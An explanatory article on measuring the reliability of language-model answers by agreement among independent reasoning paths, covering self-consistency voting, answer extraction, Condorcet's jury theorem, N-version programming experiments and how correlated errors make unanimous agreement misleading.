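# Agreement between independent lines of reasoning as a measure of reliability in AI systems

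## What is cross-path convergence, and when is it stable?

Cross-path convergence is agreement on a final answer among several attempts at the same problem that differ by more than random variation. Developers and researchers use it to judge the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can count how often answers match without knowing which answer is correct. Here, a *path* is one complete attempt, from the question as worded to a final answer. A *strategy* is the method a path follows, such as algebra or running code.

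A kitchen orders eggs in boxes of 6 and trays of 10. Nine containers arrive, holding 66 eggs. How many of the eggs came in trays? In algebra, if t is the number of trays, there are 9 − t boxes, so 6(9 − t) + 10t = 66. This gives t = 3, or 30 eggs. A short program can try every t from 0 to 9, find the one that makes the total 66, and print 10t, which is also 30. A person can also start from the simple case of nine boxes, which hold 54 eggs. Each box replaced by a tray adds 4 eggs, so it takes three trays to reach 66, and they hold 30 eggs.

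The agreement suggests that 30 is right, because a slip in the algebra and a bug in the program would be unlikely to produce the same number out of the many possible. It doesn't rule out a misreading of the question, since all three paths start from the same reading. A solver who thought the question asked for the number of trays would get 3 by every strategy, and the agreement would look just as strong.

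### How one model produces many answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should in principle give the same text every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes it more likely to draw less probable tokens. Two runs that differ in one early token can go on to produce quite different text.

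Most models now produce a series of intermediate steps, like the lines of algebra above, before they answer. This series is called a chain of reasoning, or chain of thought. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end. Many different chains can end in the same answer, and the model's probability for an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in it.

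Nobody can list all those chains, so Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled some of them in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave a model a question along with a few worked examples, sampled 40 chains, took the number after the words "The answer is" from each, and returned the most common number, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this method, called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The method is still used, but models have since improved. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports 93.18% on the same test for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller open model, with a single greedy attempt per question.

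Wang and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that correct chains, however varied, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect chains do. A recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), still teaches this idea and points out that voting can work even when a model is right only 30% of the time. Whether it does depends on how widely the wrong answers are spread. If the other 70% is split evenly among ten wrong answers, each gets 7% and the correct answer wins, but if the 70% all falls on a single wrong answer, that answer wins instead.

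### Four degrees of difference

Resampling changes the least, because only the random draws differ. The paths still share the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and whatever the model learned from its training data. Self-consistency uses resampling, so the agreement it counts falls short of cross-path convergence as defined above. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes paths that differ only through temperature as exchangeable, meaning that no path is statistically distinct from the others, and finds that their errors are independent only to a limited extent.

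Rewording a question changes its surface but not its correct answer. The paths still share the model's weights and training, and usually its strategy. They may also share a misreading if the model writes the new version itself, and a faulty rewrite leaves the model solving a different problem. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) had models rewrite maths questions and then solve them. Accuracy usually fell when a model received only its own rewrite, and on inspection the researchers attributed this to information lost from the original.

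Changing the strategy alters more of the work. If the model writes a program for a computer to run, the computer does the sums, which removes arithmetic slips. But the same model, with the same weights and training, still has to understand the problem first, so a misreading of "how many of the eggs" can end up in the program as easily as in the equation.

Using a different model also changes the weights. The paths may still share much of the training text, any flaw in the question, the software that extracts the final answer, and the difficulty of the problem. That difficulty can make errors coincide even among paths that don't influence each other.

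A greater degree of difference between paths does not always give better evidence. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* reports that changing the prompt template, the instructions wrapped around a question, changed the correlation between paths on every type of task, by an amount that depended on the model and the task. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of lessons from the AIMO 3 mathematics competition, found that at a temperature of 1.0 the correlation between attempts was already near zero, and that more varied prompts lowered the score. The two results are compatible, because when sampling has already separated the errors, a new prompt has little correlation left to remove and may just be a worse prompt. How different two paths look is a poor guide to how different their mistakes are, which has to be measured directly.

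### Measuring agreement and its stability

Suppose n paths attempt one problem and k(a) of them end in answer a. The agreement rate is the share that give the most common answer:

agreement rate = (largest k(a)) / n

If nine of twelve answers match, the agreement rate is 0.75, but other measures of the same votes can give very different values. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a consensus score based on entropy, a measure of spread. The score is 1 when all answers match, 0 when they split evenly, and 0.19 for nine votes against three. "Consensus" figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare without checking the formulas.

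The collision rate concerns wrong answers only. Let q(a) be the share of the wrong paths that end in the wrong answer a. The probability that two wrong answers match is then

collision rate = sum of q(a)² over all wrong answers a

The collision rate is 1 on a true-or-false question, since there is only one wrong answer. It is 1/3 on a question with four options if errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. On a question with an open numerical answer, it can be close to zero, unless a common mistake leads many paths to the same number. If the two paths have different error patterns, as paths from two models might, the calculation multiplies their two shares for each wrong answer instead of squaring a single share. Unlike the agreement rate, the collision rate requires an answer key.

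Neither number shows where the answers disagree. The table below gives invented answers to the egg problem from three strategies under four wordings. Wording A is the original question. B asks "How many eggs did the trays hold?", C asks "Of the 66 eggs, how many arrived in trays?", and D asks "Counting only the trays, how many eggs did the kitchen get?" The correct answer to all four is 30.

| Strategy | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
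|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Program | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Small cases | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |

The agreement rate is 0.75 over all twelve paths and 1 within each wording. Yet the agreed answer is 30 under wordings A, B and C but 3 under D, so a tester who used only wording D would see all three strategies agree on a wrong answer. If the three wrong answers were instead spread one each across A, B and C, the overall rate would still be 0.75, but 30 would be the majority answer under every wording.

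A measure of stability should tell these two cases apart. The phrase *convergence stability* has no settled meaning in research on language models. Here it means how far the agreed answer and the agreement rate survive perturbations, which are changes to a problem's wording, format, option order or language that leave its correct answer the same. Two numbers express it. Call the most common answer over all paths the overall answer. Then

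retention = (wordings whose own most common answer is the overall answer) / (all wordings)

floor = the smallest share of paths, under any one wording, that end in the overall answer

The table has a retention of 0.75 and a floor of 0. The rearranged version has a retention of 1 and a floor of 0.67. Both measures need care with small samples, and three paths per wording is very few. If each cell holds a single random sample, a stray answer may be due to chance rather than the wording. Sampling each cell repeatedly separates the two causes. The floor also tends to fall as a tester adds wordings, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used.

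The closest alternative is the "reasoning consistency" of Lai and colleagues. They vary the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the phrasing of the question or its language. For each problem, they calculate the share of solutions that reach the most frequent answer, then average the shares over problems. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) applies the same formula to paraphrases under greedy decoding, which removes random sampling, and calls the average "Semantic Stability". Both measures are agreement rates across perturbations. If applied to all twelve paths pooled together, they would give 0.75 for both the table and its rearrangement.

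In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring retention. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the original wording gives a different result from the majority over all the wordings. They also count how often a correct result turns incorrect under paraphrase. But for factual questions they grade each response only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so their measures miss a switch from one wrong answer to another, which retention would count.

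All of these measures depend on the rewordings asking the same thing, and a sceptic could say that wording D half invites the answer 3. Faghih and colleagues used a language model to write their paraphrases and dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used a model to judge whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier to test whether each version logically implied the other. Human annotators who looked at about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The few per cent of doubtful pairs are enough to account for some of the apparent instability when the measured instability is small.

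Other papers define "convergence" and "stability" differently. In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), "convergence" means that two successive outputs have become similar enough, as judged by the model that wrote them. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the stability of a half-finished chain as the share of new continuations that reach the same final answer as the original chain. Neither measure involves a change of wording.

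### When two answers count as the same

The counts so far all depend on a computer correctly detecting when two paths gave the same answer. It has to find each path's final answer in the text, put it into a standard form, and compare it with the others, and it can make an error at any of these steps.

Verma isolated the first step by generating one set of responses to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and scoring them under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The loose rule can also inflate agreement, because paths that follow similar routes produce similar intermediate results. In the egg problem, a rule that took the first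 product would extract 54 from many paths and show high agreement on a number that none of them gave as its answer.

Responses that stop too early cause a related problem. In Verma's test, 59.2% of responses were cut off at a limit of 256 tokens. If four of twelve paths have no answer and six of the other eight agree, the agreement rate is 0.75 without the unfinished paths and 0.5 with them included in the total. Including them is safer, since otherwise a model can appear more consistent by failing to finish hard problems.

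Comparing answers is no more reliable. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and gave each original and its rewrite to four widely used checking programs. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one program in its default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, and even a full stop at the end of an answer could cause a failure. Such errors count equivalent answers as different, which makes agreement look lower than it is. They appear to be the usual kind of error in programs that compare answers by rule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that these programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and that on mathematics almost everything they accept is correct.

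The opposite error is to treat different answers as the same. One of Xin's four programs allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 as equal to 10,000. Such a tolerance can also make the number of votes for an answer depend on the order in which the program compares answers, because 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 does not match 10,002. Using a language model as judge instead of rules does not clearly help, since Gupta and Joshi find that such judges tend to accept too much.

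### Stable answers can be wrong

If every 30 in the table became a 3 and every 3 became a 30, the agreement rate, the retention and the floor would keep their values, but the majority would be wrong. These measures are attractive because they don't use the correct answer, and for the same reason they cannot by themselves distinguish a reliable model from one that repeats a mistake.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, put the distinction into a formula. Let p be the model's true probability of ending in some answer. Self-consistency estimates p by the share of n samples that end there, and treats the share as confidence in the answer. The expected squared error of that confidence has two parts:

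error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first part is estimation error and shrinks as samples accumulate. The second, which the researchers call model error, does not contain n at all. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8. With 10 samples the estimation error is 0.016, and with 40 it is 0.004, but the model error is 0.64 in both cases. Further sampling only pins down more exactly how attached the model is to its mistake.

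Flouro and Chadwick asked a small model ten paraphrases of "What is the largest planet?" Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no more than two were the same. After they compressed the model, six of the ten answers were the sun. Agreement had tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the most common answer was wrong.

An answer can also settle too early within a single chain. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports on models prompted for their current answer at points along each chain. In 679 of 684 chains, these interim answers came to agree at some point, half the time within the first tenth of the chain. Answers that settled that early were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the chain ran to its end. In the first tenth of a chain, two wordings of the interim question drew different answers 54% of the time. Much of the early agreement was therefore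 unstable in the sense defined above, and changing the wording would have exposed it. The problem in the planet example is harder to detect this way because the agreement there had formed across wordings.

### Consilience and robustness

In 1840 the philosopher William Whewell used the term *consilience of inductions* for cases where a conclusion drawn from one class of facts coincides with a conclusion drawn from a different class, which he regarded as a test of a theory's truth. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) groups this with many related practices under the name *robustness*. An investigator examines a result through several independent processes of derivation or measurement, finds what stays the same across them, determines the range and conditions in which it stays the same, and explains the cases where it changes. The last two steps are easy to skip.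 In the egg table, they amount to asking why wording D turned 30 into 3.

Wimsatt borrowed the arithmetic from reliability engineering. If a result has m independent derivations and each fails with probability p, the probability that they all fail is p^m. Three derivations that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. This calculation holds only if the derivations are independent, and Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people presume independence on weak evidence and are wrong.

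Wimsatt's main case came from evolutionary biology. About a dozen mathematical models, built by biologists with opposing sympathies, agreed that selection between groups of organisms could rarely matter in evolution. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found group selection strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When Wade went back to twelve of the models, he found five recurring simplifying assumptions. All five were biologically false, and each on its own worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The agreement had looked so persuasive because the models differed in most other respects. Wimsatt traced the shared assumptions to habits of simplification that were common to the whole field and that their users had little reason to notice.

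Philosophers still disagree about what kind of difference between methods makes their agreement count as evidence. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that the usual answer, some form of statistical independence, doesn't capture the relevant kind of difference, and favours an account on which a new method helps by eliminating a rival explanation of the result. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's approach when the different means are theoretical models. Schupbach's account at least suggests a practical test for any additional path, which is to ask what mistake it would have exposed. In the egg example, the program would have exposed a slip in the algebra, but not the mistake of counting trays instead of eggs.

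## How much should agreement raise confidence?

Agreement between two lines of reasoning is good evidence that their answer is right only if they would rarely reach the same wrong answer. A short formula from probability theory gives the chance that a shared answer is right, based on how often each line is right and how often two wrong answers match. The formula assumes that the lines are independent, an assumption that fails in several ways.

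### Two paths that agree

Suppose that each of two paths solves a problem correctly with probability a, and that two wrong answers match with probability c, the collision rate. Suppose also that the paths are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given problem the outcome of one path carries no information about the outcome of the other. Both paths are then right with probability a², and they agree, since there is only one correct answer. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², but they match in only a share c of those cases. The probability that an agreed answer is correct is the probability of agreeing on the right answer divided by the probability of agreeing at all:

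P(correct, given agreement) = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²c)

The table applies this to paths that are right 60% of the time.

| Type of question | c | How often the paths agree | Agreed answer is correct | Either answer is correct if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 | 52% | 69% | 50% |
| Four options, errors spread evenly | 1/3 | 41% | 87% | 41% |
| Open answer, errors widely scattered | 0.01 | 36% | 99.6% | 38% |

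Averaged over agreement and disagreement, confidence in each row still comes to 60%. Whatever a match adds, a mismatch takes away.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A single path has odds of a/(1 − a), and a second path that agrees multiplies them by a/((1 − a)c). At a = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5 with two options, 4.5 with four and 150 with the scattered errors. Agreement raises confidence whenever a is larger than (1 − a)c, so even a path that is usually wrong can supply useful evidence. For the model that is right only 30% of the time, an agreed answer is correct with probability 0.65 if the errors fall evenly on ten wrong answers (c = 0.1). If they all fall on one wrong answer (c = 1), the probability is 0.16, which is below the model's 30% accuracy, so a match should lower confidence in the answer.

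If the second path has a different accuracy, b, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by b/((1 − b)c). A path that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1 on a true-or-false question, which adds nothing, but by 100 on an open question where c is 0.01. Suppose a tester assumes that c is 0.01 when it is really 1/3. If both paths have an accuracy of 0.6, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is 13%, about thirty times what the tester would calculate.

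### Split votes and Condorcet's theorem

With more than two paths, some will usually dissent. On a question with two options, suppose that neither option is more likely to be correct beforehand, and that each path is independently right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/q, and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so only the margin survives. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the result for a margin of d votes:

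P(majority is correct) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

At p = 0.7, the majority in an 8–6 split has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as in a 2–0 vote. Before anyone counts the votes, a majority of fourteen such paths has a 93.8% chance of being right, but that figure no longer applies once the count turns out to be 8–6.

The agreement rate is 0.57 for the 8–6 vote and 1 for the 2–0 vote, yet under these assumptions the two votes are equally good evidence, and so is a vote of 101–99. Few people would believe that of the 101–99 vote, because such an even split suggests that the paths were not right 70% of the time on this problem. The strength of the evidence depends on the margin alone only if p is known and is the same for every problem.

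The Marquis de Condorcet used the same assumptions in 1785 to prove his jury theorem, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) divides into two parts. The first is that if independent voters choose between two options, and each is right with the same probability p above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. The second is that, under the same conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With p = 0.4, a majority vote among eleven is right only 25% of the time.

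The voters need not be equally accurate. Under mild conditions, majority accuracy still approaches 1 as the number of voters grows if the average voter is right more than half the time, although adding much weaker voters can lower it at first. When there are many possible answers, the correct one only needs more votes than any other answer. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* gives the example of a four-option question on which paths are right half the time and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong answers. Among the paths that choose either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer, 75% choose the correct one.

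Independence is hard to satisfy. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that it requires the true state of the world, such as guilt or innocence in a trial, to be the latest common cause of all the votes. If the jurors all consider the same body of evidence, that evidence is a later common cause, and a misleading fingerprint misleads them all, even if they don't influence one another. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared theoretical assumptions and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

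Samples from a language model are independent for any one problem and prompt, because the software draws each path separately. This does not answer the objection, since the theorem then applies only to that problem, with that problem's p. With many samples, the vote selects the model's most probable answer, right or wrong, so its accuracy over many problems approaches the share of them on which that answer is correct.

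### Hard problems make errors coincide

Engineers met this difficulty decades earlier in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result becomes the output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such versions can be expected to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

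Their central quantity is the probability θ(x) that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, which later writers call the difficulty of x. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use, and writing E for the average and Var for the variance, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Independence therefore depends on whether difficulty varies across inputs, not on how rare errors are. A program with a 30% chance of failing on every input meets the condition for independence, while one that almost never fails, except on a few difficult inputs, violates it badly.

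*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail 0.00336% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other fails with probability 0.64, because the first failure means the input was probably a hard one.

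The same arithmetic applies to paths. Suppose a method fails on 10% of one half of the problems and 50% of the other half, or 30% overall. The table compares three ways of pairing it with a second path. Its "mirror image" is a method with the two failure rates swapped. The last column assumes each question has two possible answers, so two wrong answers always match.

| Pair of paths | Both wrong | Both right | Agreed answer is correct |
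|---|---|---|---|
| Independent over the whole set | 9% | 49% | 84% |
| Two independent runs of the method | 13% | 53% | 80% |
| The method and its mirror image | 5% | 45% | 90% |

The variance of the difficulty is 0.04, which accounts for the rise from 9% to 13%. It also raises the share on which both are right, since easy problems coincide as well as hard ones. If v is the covariance between the two paths' errors over the set of problems, and the collision rate is the same throughout, the formula for two agreeing paths of equal accuracy becomes

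P(correct, given agreement) = (a² + v) / (a² + v + ((1 − a)² + v)c)

A positive v lowers the result when paths are right more often than wrong, because it adds proportionally more to the smaller term.

The mirror-image row illustrates a result by Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They model two programs written using different development methods, A and B, with difficulty functions θA and θB. The probability that both programs fail is E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB), and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If different problems are hard for the two methods, the programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, the covariance is −0.04, which lowers the joint failure rate from 9% to 5%.

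We cannot assume that the covariance is negative. When Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from experimental programs, one set of data gave a positive value and another a negative one, and Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as contrived. Even a real difference between methods may not help if the second method is much weaker. Suppose its failure rates on the two halves were 80% and 40%. It would still do worse on the half that the original method finds easier, but both methods would fail on 14% of problems, compared with 13% for two runs of the original.

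Varying difficulty also changes how much extra votes help. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varied in practice, so they invented plausible distributions. In one of them, a single program failed twice in 10,000 runs on average, and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five versions made failures about 100 times rarer, but would have made them more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

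On an input that defeats more than half of the program versions, voting makes failure more likely, and adding versions makes it more likely still. In another of the distributions studied, seven versions did better than fewer or more. Up to seven, adding versions helped more on moderately hard inputs than it hurt on the hardest ones. Beyond seven, the remaining gains were too small to make up for the losses.

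### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, under instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

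Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct with exact arithmetic but gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused them. They limited their conclusion to the one task they had studied. They also counted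 any departure from the reference output as a failure, so the experiment measured how often programs were wrong together, whether or not their wrong outputs matched.

Diversity still improved reliability. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were less reliable than some individual programs.

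*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, using five coding tools. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Taking the majority answer from three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

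Voting removed the rare, erratic failures but not a shared one, which the average does not show. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, but at least 5% of the groups failed 419 times or close to it. Within each language, two or more programs also failed together on 419 inputs. Many of the programs had computed the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and using a different language did not prevent this mistake.

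### When more agreement lowers confidence

An extreme case of varying difficulty is a problem on which every path falls for the same wrong answer. Call such problems traps. Suppose 5% of problems are traps, and on the other 95% each path is independently right with probability 0.8. Ignore chance matches between wrong answers outside the traps. All n paths agree on a correct answer with probability 0.95 × 0.8^n, and on a wrong one with probability 0.05, whatever n is. Hence

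P(correct, given that all n agree) = 0.95 × 0.8^n / (0.95 × 0.8^n + 0.05)

The table shows the effect of increasing n. The last column is for a second set of problems, of which half are so easy that every path leads to the right answer, 45% are ordinary and 5% are traps.

| Number of paths, n | How often all agree (first set) | Unanimous answer is correct (first set) | Unanimous answer is correct (second set) |
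|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 66% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 54% | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 36% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 15% | 67.1% | 91.6% |
| 20 | 6% | 18.0% | 91.0% |

In the first set, confidence in a unanimous answer peaks at two paths and then falls. From fourteen paths onwards, a unanimous answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Twenty paths that are each right 80% of the time will seldom all be right, so few ordinary problems produce a unanimous answer, and most unanimous answers come from traps. A vote of sixteen to four would justify far more confidence, because under these assumptions the paths never disagree on a trap.

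*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect outside computing. In one example, a Roman pot dug up in Britain may be made of British or Italian clay. A laboratory test for British clay errs 30% of the time. But 1% of pots are contaminated, because their workshops deliberately added the element the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If the two origins are equally likely at the start, confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. It falls to about 62% after twenty, because a run that long is more typical of a contaminated pot, and the test cannot show where a contaminated pot was made.

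Gunn and colleagues applied the same model to witnesses picking a suspect out of a police line-up, using error rates from experiments. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. They also cited a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if every judge found him guilty.

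In Gunn and colleagues' examples, confidence falls towards 50% because the hidden fault makes the evidence uninformative, whereas in the trap model it falls towards zero because a trap always produces a wrong answer. Gunn and colleagues also note that if the faulty test is still slightly informative, confidence falls for a while and then rises again as results accumulate. For a language model, this would correspond to problems on which most reasoning paths go wrong but a few reliably succeed.

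The second set in the table is closer to typical use, where many questions are easy. As n grows, fewer ordinary problems produce unanimous answers, while the easy problems and the traps still do. The share of unanimous answers that are correct therefore approaches 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or 91%. In general, if a share e of problems is perfectly easy and a share t is traps, the limit is e/(e + t). Adding more paths cannot raise this limit, but a method that gets fewer of the traps wrong can.

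Real problems are not so neatly divided. If paths get the easy half right 99% of the time instead of always, a unanimous answer is correct 89% of the time when twenty paths agree and 79% when a hundred do. Long runs of agreement are reassuring only if the model's right answers on its easiest problems are more repeatable than its wrong answers on its worst ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for panels of models in which difficulty varies continuously and there is a single shared wrong answer.

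### The effective number of paths

Researchers often express correlated votes as a smaller number of independent ones. Score each path 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that each score has variance s = a(1 − a), and suppose that every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores is ns from the individual scores plus n(n − 1)ρs from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

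variance of the average = s(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of m uncorrelated scores would have variance s/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of paths:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the earlier example of a method with failure rates of 10% and 50%, the error correlation is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. Twenty runs therefore count as 4.3 independent runs, and no number of runs can count as more than 5.25. In practice, the count can get close to its limit quickly. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* reports that on GSM8K, 32 paths reached 96% to 98% of the limit in three families of models.

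In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model labelled the logical relation between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones.

The formulas for independent votes fail when an effective number such as 2 or 5 is used as the number of votes. The table below shows why, using three invented sets of two-option problems. In all three, the average accuracy is 0.76 and the error correlation is 1/6, so twenty paths have an effective number of 4.8.

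| How accuracy varies over the problems | Majority accuracy with unlimited paths | Answer is correct when 20 of 20 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on 5% of problems, 0.8 on the rest | 95% | 18% |
| Varies smoothly (a beta distribution) | 90.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.934 on one half, 0.586 on the other | 100% | over 99.99% |

Treating a unanimous vote of twenty as 4.8 independent votes would give a confidence of 99.6% in every row. That is roughly right for the smooth distribution but far too high for the set with traps. The smooth distribution also has the lowest majority accuracy of the three, although its unanimous answers are highly reliable. The effective number depends only on the average accuracy and the average correlation between pairs, so it misses the extremes of the distribution, on which the reliability of a unanimous vote of twenty depends. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single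 correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

The effective number also doesn't reflect which wrong answer each path gives. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, a co-failure rate of 5.1%. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those pairs, a false agreement rate of 2.9%, and on the other 22 their disagreement would have given a warning. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs in total and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, whereas Kohli's calculation for nine independent judges gave 99.99%.

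### Correlation across problems and dependence within one

A correlation calculated over a whole set of problems can come from two sources. Some problems are harder than others, so failures gather on the hard ones, or the paths may be linked even on a single problem. The covariance over the whole set is the sum of the two:

covariance over the set = covariance of the two paths' difficulties + average covariance within a problem

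When a developer samples one model repeatedly on the same prompt, the draws are independent, so their covariance within each problem is zero. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* points out that the correlation across the whole set of problems then equals the variance of accuracy between problems divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. This correlation can be large even though no path influences another.

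For the same reason, the correlation depends on the test set as much as on the model. In the earlier example, the method with failure rates of 10% and 50% would have a correlation of 0.19 across both halves of the test set, but zero on the hard half alone, because the problems there are all equally difficult. Two published correlations are comparable only if their test problems have a similar spread of difficulty.

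Dependence within a problem arises when paths share something that could have turned out differently. Suppose a model rewrites a question before solving it. One rewrite in ten loses essential information, and the model then always fails. With a good rewrite it succeeds 90% of the time, so each path is right 81% of the time overall. If two paths each make their own rewrite, both fail with probability 0.19², or 3.6%. If they share one rewrite, each is still right 81% of the time, but both fail 10.9% of the time. Paths that read each other's answers or work from the same retrieved document can become dependent in a similar way.

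A correlation over the whole set of problems doesn't show whether its source is a shared rewrite or document, or the difficulty of the problems. To find out, a tester can repeat the entire procedure, including the rewriting, many times on one problem and check whether the two paths tend to fail in the same repetitions. If they do, giving each path its own rewrite or document will help. If the correlation comes only from difficulty, the paths are already as separate as they can be, and any improvement has to come from a method that tends to fail on different problems.

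Some methods for combining answers build in this distinction. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) assumes that models are independent only within a single question, and gives each question its own difficulty, because models tend to do well together on easy questions and badly together on hard ones. This assumption is much weaker than independence over a whole dataset, but it depends on measuring difficulty well. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators and sorted the sentence pairs into three levels. Allowing for these levels explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Using ten levels explained 13.5%.

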